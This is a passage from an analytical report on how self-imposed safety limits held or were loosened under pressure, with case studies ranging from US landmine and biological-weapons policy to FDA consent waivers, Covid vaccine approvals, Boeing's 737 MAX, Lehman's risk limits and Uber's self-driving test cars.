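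The memo keeps Bush's promise about long-lasting mines. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that disables it if self-destruction fails. Officials in 2020 put the chance of a mine staying active beyond its set period at 6 in a million, though that figure came from the department that wanted to keep the mines. This part of the policy has now survived four changes of president. It is also the part that restricts the military least, since a mine that lasts 30 days does most of what a commander wants.

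Throughout these policy changes, the United States kept a large stock of mines, about three million in 2014. The Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* explains that Obama had promised to destroy those not needed for South Korea. Doing so would have made his policy slower to reverse. Hegseth's interim rules allow mines to be destroyed only if they are unsafe or do not work.

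### Five countries leave the Ottawa treaty

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland had gone further than the United States and accepted a complete ban by treaty. All five gave notice of withdrawal in the summer of 2025. The Baltic states left in December, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

Their reasons were nearly identical. They are close to Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines heavily in Ukraine, and they thought it was no longer safe to give up a weapon their likely enemy would use. Estonia mainly wanted the option, and its defence minister said it had no plans to stockpile or use the mines. Finland and Lithuania, however, prepared to manufacture them, and Poland later said it would too. Finland had always been a reluctant member, joining only in 2012 and then destroying about a million mines that its army had counted on to defend a very long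 border.

Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty. It was already a NATO member when it joined the treaty, its border with Russia is far shorter than Finland's, and its politicians had helped create the ban, any of which might explain the difference. Still, its decision shows that the Russian threat did not force governments to leave.

The treaty's exit rule probably affected when the five countries left. A member can leave after six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The negotiators wanted to stop governments from dropping the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. But the rule also gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave early. The five countries left in peacetime, before anyone could know whether they would need the mines.

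Ukraine could not leave because it was already at war, so in 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. According to the Arms Control Association, the other members replied that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and asked Ukraine to keep working with them. They could not force Ukraine to comply. Under the treaty, though, its position was plainly a breach, whereas the five countries' withdrawals were legal.

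### Biological weapons and blinding lasers

Two American limits have lasted much longer. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and three months later he added toxins, poisons made by living things. The United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973 and kept only defensive research.

The biological weapons Nixon gave up were of limited use. Germs act slowly, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to end the programme. But the country had a working factory and filled munitions, and large trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons could infect people over a wide area. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the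 option. The programme would probably have continued without Nixon's decision, so the bar counts as kept, although the military lost little that it valued.

In 1975 a Senate inquiry learned that a few CIA officers had not complied with the president's order and had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. The evasion was small in scale, and it came to light only because Congress was investigating the agency for other reasons.

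The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then broke it by expanding a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Ken Alibek, the programme's former deputy head, wrote after moving to the United States that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon had ended the American programme, and assumed it was hidden too.

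Morrow's point about visibility helps to explain this, since a plant that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Nixon's restraint was real, but he could not prove it, so it did little to restrain his rival. When defectors revealed the size of the Soviet programme around 1990, the United States still did not restart its own, even though its rival had broken the rule and moved far ahead. This is evidence that restraint does not always depend on reciprocity, but it is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time and the case for nuclear deterrence had not changed.

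The laser case more closely resembles a product launch. In the early 1990s the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser to disable enemy sights and sensors. It could also permanently blind anyone looking through them. The legal review did not block the weapon, because Army lawyers had concluded in 1988 that using lasers to blind soldiers would be lawful. They reasoned that blinding was no worse than the death or wounds that ordinary weapons cause.

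Human rights groups and the Red Cross campaigned against such weapons, and in September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The army cancelled the rifle laser in October, the same month governments agreed on a treaty banning blinding lasers. The army had been about to start production, so at least part of it wanted the weapon. But a cheap blinding device would threaten American pilots and tank crews more than most, and a Chinese company was already advertising one. The military also kept lasers that find ranges, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle people, which covered most of what it needed.

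Both weapons had supporters, but neither was central to how any service planned to fight, and the United States had a substitute for each. The same was true of poison gas in the Second World War. By holding back in these cases, the United States also avoided setting an example for other countries to copy. But neither bar was ever tested in a war that commanders thought they might lose without the weapon.

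### Limits on expected civilian deaths

Some armies also require an officer to get a more senior person's approval for any attack expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. The laws of war forbid attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but they set no numerical limit. An army may set its own to make decisions more consistent, and it can raise that limit quickly.

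Israel loosened its limits on risk to civilians on 7 October 2023, according to a December 2024 *New York Times* investigation based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. In earlier campaigns in Gaza, officers could often approve a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths. They could sometimes risk five and only rarely ten or more. Within hours of the Hamas-led attack, which killed about 1,200 people, an order allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on ordinary fighters. The next day the high command limited the number of civilians endangered by all strikes to 500 a day, and two days later it removed that limit. It approved strikes on some senior Hamas commanders that each endangered more than 100 civilians. From November, facing international criticism and needing to conserve ammunition, it tightened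 some rules, though they remained looser than before the war.

The Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules but said its forces had continued to obey the law. It said the war was unlike any other because of the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and the group's practice of hiding among civilians. The figures come largely from anonymous officers, but the military confirmed the change, so the dispute is mainly about whether the new limits were lawful. Critics doubt that killing one low-ranking fighter could ever justify 20 civilian deaths.

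The per-strike limit was narrowed and the daily limit was repealed. The generals who loosened the rules on 7 October had worked under the stricter ones the day before, so a sudden shock was enough to loosen them, as the theory predicts. Downes linked such changes to long and costly wars, but this change took less than a day.

The Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm weakened even though the United States had not suffered an attack or a defeat. After a drone strike in Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to help commanders foresee such deaths, investigate them and learn from mistakes. The department hired specialists for its regional commands and opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress wrote into law. In early 2025, the Pentagon moved to close the centre and the policy office behind the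 plan because Hegseth, the new secretary, thought earlier rules had restricted soldiers too much.

A year later, in the first days of war with Iran, American forces hit a girls' school that was labelled as a military site, reportedly because the data were out of date (NOTUS). The programme's job included checking for outdated information about what was in a building, but nobody can show that a fully staffed programme would have caught this error. The law that created the centre made it harder to abolish outright, but it gave the centre no power to stop a strike and could not make commanders listen to its staff.

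## Drug and vaccine safeguards in wars and epidemics

An army usually judges its own weapons, but the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (P.L. 75–717, 1938) forbids anyone to market a new drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug company first tests the drug in the laboratory and in animals, then in a small group of people and, if that goes well, in larger groups. The FDA uses the results to decide whether the drug is safe and effective enough to sell. The law also generally requires people who take an unapproved drug to give informed consent, which means agreeing after someone has explained the risks.

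Other safeguards are voluntary. In an emergency, the FDA has some freedom over how much safety data to require, and it sets its own targets for how quickly to review a drug. Companies can wait longer than the law requires, or refuse to sell their products for some uses, as drug makers have done with executions.

### Unapproved drugs in the Gulf War

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Pentagon feared that American troops would face nerve gas and germ weapons. It had two products that might help, pyridostigmine bromide tablets and a vaccine against botulinum toxin. The tablets, taken before a nerve gas attack, were meant to make the antidotes work better. Doctors already prescribed the drug in much larger doses for a muscle disease. The FDA had approved neither product for these purposes, so both counted as experimental and any soldier could refuse them.

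According to *The History of the Interim Rule*, a chapter of a study by the research organisation RAND, the Pentagon asked the FDA to waive consent, although it could have argued that Congress never wrote the drug laws with battlefields in mind, and issued its own rules. At a meeting in August, FDA officials asked who would decide if they objected to a product that the military wanted to use, but nobody there settled the question.

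The law already let doctors proceed without consent when obtaining it was "not feasible", for example because a patient was unconscious. Soldiers waiting at a base in Saudi Arabia could give or refuse consent. But Enrique Mendez, the Pentagon's head of health affairs, argued that "military combat is different" because a soldier who refused protection would endanger himself and his unit, and his commander could not excuse him from the mission. The FDA accepted the argument and on 21 December 1990 issued a rule letting its commissioner waive consent for a particular product in a particular operation if no satisfactory alternative existed. The agency had stretched "not feasible" to cover cases where the army could ask for consent but could not accept a refusal. Schelling expected this kind of reinterpretation from a party that wants to retreat without breaking its word.

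The Pentagon applied a week later, and the commissioner, David Kessler, signed both waivers on 8 January 1991, a week before the deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait. His reviewers' one objection was that Army manuals implied human studies had proved the tablets effective, when all the evidence came from animals. The Pentagon added an information sheet that corrected this.

An anonymous soldier and his wife sued. On 31 January, during the war, a judge dismissed the case, *Doe v. Sullivan*, on the grounds that courts should not second-guess a military decision. An appeals court rejected that reasoning but upheld the FDA's rule by two votes to one in July, four months after the Pentagon had told the FDA that it no longer needed the waivers. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion, thought that courts and Congress could best consider the question "after the battle fire is extinguished and before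 it is rekindled". Even if she was right, soldiers could not count on a court to protect them during the war.

More than 250,000 troops took the tablets. In one group of 41,650 soldiers, about half reported side effects, mostly tolerable, and the tablets led to 483 visits to aid stations or clinics. The military gave only about 8,000 doses of the botulinum vaccine. Because the military didn't have enough vaccine for everyone, commanders made it voluntary after all, which made one of the two waivers unnecessary.

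The waivers required the military to inform the troops, monitor how they used the products and report to the FDA, but it met these conditions badly. Many soldiers received little information, and nobody kept reliable records of who had taken what. When veterans later developed unexplained illnesses, investigators could not work out who had been exposed. Sidney Wolfe, whose consumer group had represented the soldier in court, accused the Pentagon in *Statement on Petition to Repeal DOD/FDA Regulation* of having "flagrantly violated" its agreements with the FDA. The RAND history is less critical, noting that the military had only a week between the waivers and the fighting, and that instructions passed through a long chain of offices.

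In this report's terms, the FDA waived the consent rule and the Pentagon then evaded some of the waiver's conditions, probably more through haste than intent. The lesson is that if an escape clause depends on careful record-keeping, someone has to set up the records before the emergency.

### Moving the decision to the president

In 1997 the FDA asked the public whether to keep the rule. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent, Exception From General Requirements* (1999) reports that 119 of the 134 comments called for revoking the rule and two, including the Pentagon's, supported keeping it. Congress then took the decision away from the FDA. U.S. Code's *Armed Forces* sets out the later versions of the law.

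| From | Who could waive troops' consent | Permitted grounds |
|---|---|---|
| December 1990 | FDA commissioner, at the Pentagon's request | Consent is not feasible in combat, and no satisfactory alternative exists |
| October 1998 | President only | Consent is not feasible, is against the soldier's interests, or is against national security |
| October 2004 | President only | Consent is against national security |

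The 1998 law made the waiver harder to get by requiring the president to sign it and the defense secretary to notify senior members of Congress. The 2004 amendment cut the grounds for a waiver from three to one, but the two it removed were those on which the president had to apply the FDA's medical criteria. The remaining ground requires a written judgement about national security. Under a 1999 executive order, the president must still consider the FDA's criteria, but a president can rewrite that order.

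Anthrax vaccination was the first serious test of the new arrangement. The Pentagon had been ordering troops to take an anthrax vaccine, and some sued, arguing that the FDA had never properly approved it for inhaled anthrax. In October 2004, while American forces were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, a judge ruled it illegal to give troops the vaccine without their consent or a presidential waiver, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld*. President Bush did not sign a waiver, and the programme became voluntary until the FDA had reconsidered the vaccine.

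To restart vaccinations in the meantime, the Pentagon used a new procedure called an emergency use authorization (EUA), first issued in January 2005 for the anthrax vaccine. Under a 2004 law, the FDA can permit an unapproved product in a declared emergency if it is reasonable to believe the product may work, its likely benefits outweigh its likely risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. Ordinary approval requires much stronger evidence. People offered a product under an EUA can normally refuse it, and the U.S. Code's *Emergency use products* (2018) again lets only the president take that choice away from troops.

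Under this rule, American troops could refuse the Covid-19 vaccines for eight months after the first EUA in December 2020. On 9 August 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin announced that he would require vaccination by mid-September or as soon as the FDA fully approved a vaccine, whichever came first. Without full approval, he would have needed a waiver from President Biden (Defense One, 2021). The FDA approved Pfizer's vaccine on 23 August, and Austin gave the order the next day (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The order covered only fully licensed vaccines.

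The bar was kept, but it might not have lasted much longer, since Austin had already set a date for going ahead without the FDA. It was also easier to keep than the 1990 version because troops who wanted the vaccine could have it. Still, no president appears to have signed a waiver of either kind since Congress created the power. In 1991, an official little known to voters signed instead. A president who forces soldiers to take an experimental drug will have to answer for it if they fall ill, and that seems to have deterred presidents even in wartime.

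### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a flu virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Nobody knew whether it would spread. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) recall one reason for hurrying. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished that year's supply. They would normally have slaughtered their roosters at that point, which would have delayed any new production by months. David Sencer, then head of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole population. One expert adviser preferred to stockpile the vaccine and wait. President Ford accepted Sencer's plan in March.

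Trials began in April. By June they had shown that a single dose did not work well for children, because one type of vaccine gave many of them sore arms or fevers and the other did not protect them. Officials held back the children's vaccine and ordered more trials. By November they knew that children needed two doses of the milder type, but they had enough for only one child in twelve.

This bar appears to have been kept, but it may have had an unwritten exception for a pandemic, which never came. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a participant says the experts privately understood that in a pandemic they would give children single shots of the harsher vaccine, and that mothers would not mind.

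The manufacturers refused much more firmly. In late June the insurance industry announced it would not cover them, mainly because so many vaccinations would lead to a large number of lawsuits, and even baseless ones cost money to fight. The manufacturers then refused to bottle the vaccine, and about 100 million doses sat in vats. The president complained of "petty wrangling", and members of Congress accused the insurers of blackmail.

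Congress was reluctant to help until early August, when a mysterious illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For a few days, swine flu seemed a possible cause. The CDC ruled it out on 5 August, but Congress still passed the bill, and Ford signed it on 12 August. Anyone injured by the vaccine would now have to claim against the federal government, which could try to recover the money from a negligent manufacturer.

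The manufacturers had held out for seven weeks against the president, Congress and the press, and they got most of what they wanted. Their concern was money rather than safety, but the episode still fits the prediction that outside enforcement matters. Experts' doubts about whether anyone needed the vaccine had not stopped it, but the prospect of paying for injuries did. The new law removed most of that restraint. It may also have made people suspicious, since Sencer and Millar think the public took the manufacturers' demand for protection as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine. *Legal Landscape* (2010) describes how Congress has since tended to combine liability protection with compensation for people injured by vaccines.

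Vaccinations began on 1 October. In the third week of November, a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, after a flu shot. Denton Peterson, a state official, phoned the CDC, but a doctor there showed no interest in a single case. Peterson was worried enough to search the medical literature and found earlier reports. Within a week he knew of three more cases, and Alabama had three as well. The CDC surveyed neurologists in eleven states and found that the syndrome seemed to be more common among vaccinated people. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* puts the early estimate at about seven times the normal rate.

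Some of the government's advisers doubted that the vaccine was responsible. But they agreed that a consent form could not describe a risk that nobody had measured, so vaccination had to stop while they measured it. Ford approved the halt on 16 December. About 45 million people had received the vaccine in ten weeks. By January the CDC estimated that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times more likely, but that the risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, with a 1 in 2 million risk of death. For 45 million people, that comes to about 430 cases and just over 20 deaths.

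Ford and Sencer both had reasons to continue the programme. Ford had staked his reputation on it, and the government had budgeted $137 million for it. But by December only one known case of swine flu since Fort Dix, in Missouri, could not be traced directly to pigs, so stopping probably led to few or no deaths. Sencer and Millar write that if the virus had been spreading, the benefits of vaccination would have far outweighed the risk. The halt is therefore good evidence that monitoring can stop a project its sponsors are attached to, but weak evidence of what officials would do in a real pandemic.

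In April 2021, while Covid-19 was still killing hundreds of Americans a day, federal agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six women among nearly seven million recipients developed a rare type of blood clot. The pause lasted ten days and ended with a new warning on the label. Officials were willing to stop using a vaccine even in an epidemic, but the country had plenty of two others. The United States similarly had substitutes for the weapons it gave up most easily.

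Sencer and Millar call the CDC's system for detecting side effects the programme's "Trojan horse". The system worked, and they were proud of it. But Sencer lost his job within two months of the halt, and officials who saw this could reasonably conclude that looking hard for problems could hurt their careers.

### Hydroxychloroquine and the vaccine makers' pledge

In March 2020 President Trump began promoting hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. The evidence at the time consisted of laboratory work and a few small, weak studies. On 28 March the FDA issued an emergency use authorization (EUA) that let hospitals give hydroxychloroquine and a related drug from the national stockpile to patients who could not join a trial. Rick Bright, whose agency had formally requested the EUA, later alleged that his superiors had put him under political pressure.

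On 5 June RECOVERY, a large British trial, reported that hydroxychloroquine did not save lives. About a quarter of patients died within 28 days, whether or not they received it. The FDA revoked the EUA on 15 June, saying that the drug was unlikely to work and could cause serious heart problems. The agency had waived its normal standard for eleven weeks and restored it once it had good evidence. Doctors could prescribe hydroxychloroquine throughout because the FDA had already approved it for other diseases, so the waiver and its withdrawal affected fewer patients than the publicity suggested.

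The episode made people wonder whether the FDA would also give way over a vaccine, which Trump suggested might be ready before the 3 November election. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said they would get vaccinated fell from 72% in May to 51% in September.

On 8 September the chief executives of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, signed a public pledge. They promised to apply for approval or an EUA only after a large final-stage trial, designed to meet the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA, had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective.

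The FDA meanwhile decided to ask that at least half of the participants be observed for at least two months after their last dose. It reasoned that harmful reactions to vaccines generally begin within about six weeks. The White House, which had to clear the guidance, delayed it for about two weeks. On 6 October the FDA published the requirement anyway, in briefing papers for its outside advisers, and the White House then gave way. Trump called the rule a "political hit job" because it made a vaccine before the election practically impossible.

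Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked. It applied for an emergency use authorization on 20 November, once it had the two months of safety data, and the FDA granted it on 11 December. The FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine a week later.

Both the pledge and the FDA's two-month requirement were kept, but neither had to hold for long. Pfizer had hoped for a first result in late October, so the requirement probably delayed its application by a few weeks at most. The requirement also offered only limited protection. About 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in the trial. If it had carried the same risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome as the 1976 vaccine, about 0.2 cases would have been expected among them, so only monitoring after release could have detected the risk.

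### Why the pledge held

If one company had broken the pledge, the eight rivals still keeping it would have known. An application to the FDA is a single, visible act, unlike the quality of a company's research, so a breach would have been as easy to identify as the use of poison gas. Because its rivals had made the same promise, each company also had less reason to fear that it would lose the market by waiting.

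The companies also had a commercial interest in waiting. They needed healthy people to volunteer for an injection, and a dangerous vaccine could have damaged sales of all their other products. Lawsuits were a smaller concern, because the federal government had already shielded makers of Covid-19 vaccines from most of them, as it had for the swine flu vaccine. Concern for their reputations gave the companies much of the reason for caution that liability had given vaccine makers in 1976.

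The regulator probably mattered most. Selling a vaccine without the FDA's permission was illegal, and the government's contract with Pfizer paid for doses only if the FDA authorised them. The companies pledged not to request an authorisation that the FDA should have refused anyway, but in September 2020 nobody could be sure that it would refuse. The pledge helped because the FDA could hardly authorise a vaccine early if no company applied. Hydroxychloroquine had no such protection, because the request came from inside the government. The pledge also made it easier for FDA officials to resist the White House, since the industry they regulated was not complaining about the delay.

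However, the companies promised to meet regulators' requirements, so if the White House had forced the FDA to lower them, a company could have applied sooner and still claimed to have kept its word. The pledge and the FDA supported each other, and probably neither would have withstood the pressure as well alone.

Russia is an example of what could happen without that separation. The same government owned the research institute that developed the Sputnik V vaccine, employed the regulator and wanted the prestige of being first. On 11 August 2020 President Putin announced that the health ministry had registered the vaccine. Researchers had tested it on 76 people, and the large trial had not begun. A decree earlier that year had allowed faster registration in emergencies, so the government could legally waive its usual standard.

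The vaccine turned out to work well. The first results from the large trial, published in *The Lancet* in February 2021, put its effectiveness at 91.6%. But nobody knew this the previous August, and several other Covid-19 vaccines failed in trials, so the result does not make the decision a good one. In a Levada Center poll early in 2021, 62% of Russians said they were not willing to take Sputnik V, though many also distrusted their government's health advice for reasons unrelated to the decision.

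Russia had gone ahead with Sputnik V under weaker safeguards, and some AI labs' escape clauses apply when a rival does this. Four weeks later, the nine companies publicly committed to waiting. But Sputnik V was never likely to take their American or European customers, so they lost some prestige but very little revenue because of Russia's lead.

### What waiting cost

Critics of the FDA argue that people died because of the agency's caution. By mid-December 2020 Covid-19 was killing about 2,500 Americans a day, and the FDA took three weeks to review Pfizer's application. Britain authorised the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States.

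It is hard to say how many lives those nine days would have saved, because the first doses were scarce and took weeks to give full protection. Nursing homes, which had priority for the first doses, were losing about 5,000 residents a week. By a rough calculation, completely protecting every home nine days sooner would have saved about 6,400 people. The real number would have been lower, since vaccines do not prevent every death and a company could not have shipped doses it had not yet made.

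Defenders of the FDA reply that a hasty decision would have discouraged people from getting vaccinated. If it had led 1% of the 54 million Americans aged 65 or over to refuse the vaccine, and 1% of those who refused had died as a result, there would have been 5,400 deaths, nearly as many as the delay could have caused in nursing homes. Both percentages are guesses, and small changes to them would reverse the comparison. The case for the extra nine days therefore depends heavily on how much careful review increases public trust, which nobody has measured well. The case for waiting for the trial is much stronger, because before November nobody knew whether the vaccine worked.

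### Approvals close to a deadline

Reviewers also face pressure in ordinary years. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency promises to decide on most applications by a deadline. In 2008 the target was 90% within ten months, or six for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, but the fees paid for about half of its work on new drugs.

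*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) tested whether the FDA's review deadlines led to worse decisions. It found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, meaning that they left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines and Safety Risks*.

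Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With numbers this small, four or five overlooked warnings could change the result considerably, but here the gap remained after the correction. The two sides also seemed to disagree about which approvals were close to a deadline. An FDA official told a conference that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, whereas Carpenter and colleagues put only 28% of drugs in that group.

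A more basic problem is that the drugs may have differed from the start. Reviewers may take longer over a drug with worrying results, so it reaches the deadline because it is risky. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli made a similar complaint in *Time Enough for Safety*, saying that a follow-up study Carpenter published with other colleagues in 2012 left out obvious alternative explanations and still contained errors. Nardinelli worked for the FDA, which had an interest in the answer. The complaint is still fair, and the finding is plausible but unproven.

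If this account is right, the harm occurred even though the written standard never changed. Reviewers applied the same legal test on the day before a deadline as they did months earlier, but they may have had less time to follow up on doubts. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study did something similar when they feared a rival. They planned nearly as many checks but allowed much less time.

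The FDA has since promised to go faster still. In June 2025 it announced a national priority voucher for companies whose drugs serve goals such as meeting a public health crisis or moving manufacturing to the United States. A company with a voucher can expect a decision one or two months after its final application, instead of the usual ten to twelve. The company submits some material in advance, and senior officials from different offices discuss the drug at a one-day meeting. A reviewer who finds a possible problem in the fifth week has days rather than months to investigate it, although early submission may make up for some of the lost time. By then, the agency's leaders have already named the drug a national priority. The FDA had awarded more than a dozen vouchers by the end of 2025. Black box warnings and withdrawals often come years after approval, so the safety record of these drugs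 will not be clear for some time.

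## Companies' own safety and use limits under commercial and state pressure

Aircraft makers need approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the FAA lets some of a manufacturer's own employees do part of the checking. These "authorized representatives" judge for the FAA whether a design meets its rules, while the manufacturer pays their salaries. Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

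### Boeing and the simulator

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a short-haul jet with engines expected to be up to 15% more fuel-efficient. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737 and would probably build a new plane instead, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, reportedly warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. By August Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737 after all.

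Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their existing 737 pilots to the 737 MAX without simulator training. In December 2011 it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million a plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on Southwest's planes alone.

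The larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. The company set its own conditions for the software, including that it should "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". These conditions were the closest thing to a deployment bar on MCAS, and the managers of the 737 MAX programme could decide whether the design was good enough. They had several reasons to hold it back:

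- In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.
- In June 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed.
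- In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble. Boeing still delivered the plane with MCAS relying on one sensor.
- In March 2016 managers approved a more powerful version. Within hours, Boeing got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign. He later told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had reacted slowly. At least four authorized representatives knew about the slow reaction, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

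In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report pressure, but employees who know how to report it may still be afraid to.

The FAA certified the plane in March 2017 without requiring simulator training. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly and the pilots could not recover. Boeing had evaded its own conditions, which were still in a design document in June 2018. Its engineers may have believed pilots would cope, however.

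Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the most damaging evidence comes from Boeing's own documents. The report also reflects badly on the FAA, which estimated after the first crash that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let the planes keep flying.

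The deal with Southwest tied Boeing's hands, in Fearon's sense, but it committed the company to avoiding training. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding that followed the crashes at more than $18 billion, far more than the $400 million it stood to lose under the deal. But while Boeing was designing the plane, the price cut was written into a contract and a crash was only a possibility.

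### Lehman's "binding" limit

Lehman Brothers was an investment bank whose bankruptcy in September 2008 greatly worsened the financial crisis. It limited its "risk appetite", the revenue it was "prepared to lose" in a year, as it explained to its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005). It also assured the SEC in writing that this limit "could not be exceeded under any circumstances", according to testimony published by the House Financial Services Committee (2010).

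Until 2006 Lehman mostly bought mortgages and loans in order to sell them on. Its chief executive, Richard Fuld, then came to believe that rival banks were making large profits by keeping such investments, and that Lehman was missing out. Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, an investigation for the bankruptcy court, described what happened to the limits once Lehman changed its strategy:

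- Between December 2006 and December 2007, Lehman raised its overall limit three times, from $2.3 billion to $4.0 billion.
- It exceeded its limit on commercial property by 70% and its limit on leveraged loans (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt) by 100%.
- From May to August 2007 it left some of its largest risks out of the calculation, mainly a $2.3 billion stake in Archstone, a property company. Counting this stake promptly would have put Lehman over its overall limit.
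- It left its commercial property out of its stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a crisis.

In July 2007, while Archstone was missing from the calculation, a Lehman risk manager told SEC staff that the risk appetite limit was a true, hard limit, whereas another of the bank's measures was more of a "speed bump". Someone who knew only whether Lehman was within the risk appetite limit would have been badly misled, because the limit itself rose. A risk of $3 billion would have exceeded it in December 2006 but not a year later.

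Lehman had a large risk management staff, but Valukas found that senior executives regularly overruled them because they cared more about increasing profits. He did not think this gave the bank's creditors a good case against the executives, because the limits had no legal force and the executives had told the board more than once that they were taking more risk in order to grow. Lehman raised its overall risk limit more than once, and also evaded it by going over it or not counting some risks. The bank's net assets grew by 48% in little more than a year, and much of the growth was in investments that would be hard to sell in a downturn.

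The SEC could have held Lehman to its written assurance, but Valukas told Congress that the agency knew the bank was over its limits and acquiesced.

### Uber's test cars

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

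According to Just Auto's report on the NTSB's early findings, the software in Uber's self-driving car determined 1.3 seconds before the fatal crash that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had not enabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the person behind the wheel to step in. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* later reported more precisely that the software delayed any planned braking for one second in case of a false alarm. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 18 metres in that time. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was in control.

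Uber's engineers had to avoid needless braking, because a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag may be hit from behind. But if the software cannot brake in an emergency, the human driver has to be alert, and Uber had made that less likely. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, according to Streetsblog USA. Uber said the second person had mainly been there to record data, but a second person might have noticed that the driver was looking at her phone.

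The decision was up to Uber's self-driving division, which was behind its main rival, Waymo. The *New York Times* reported in March 2018 that the division was under pressure to start a driverless taxi service by the end of the year. Nobody has shown that this pressure caused the cut in staff. The NTSB found that the division had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, so it is not clear who could have objected.

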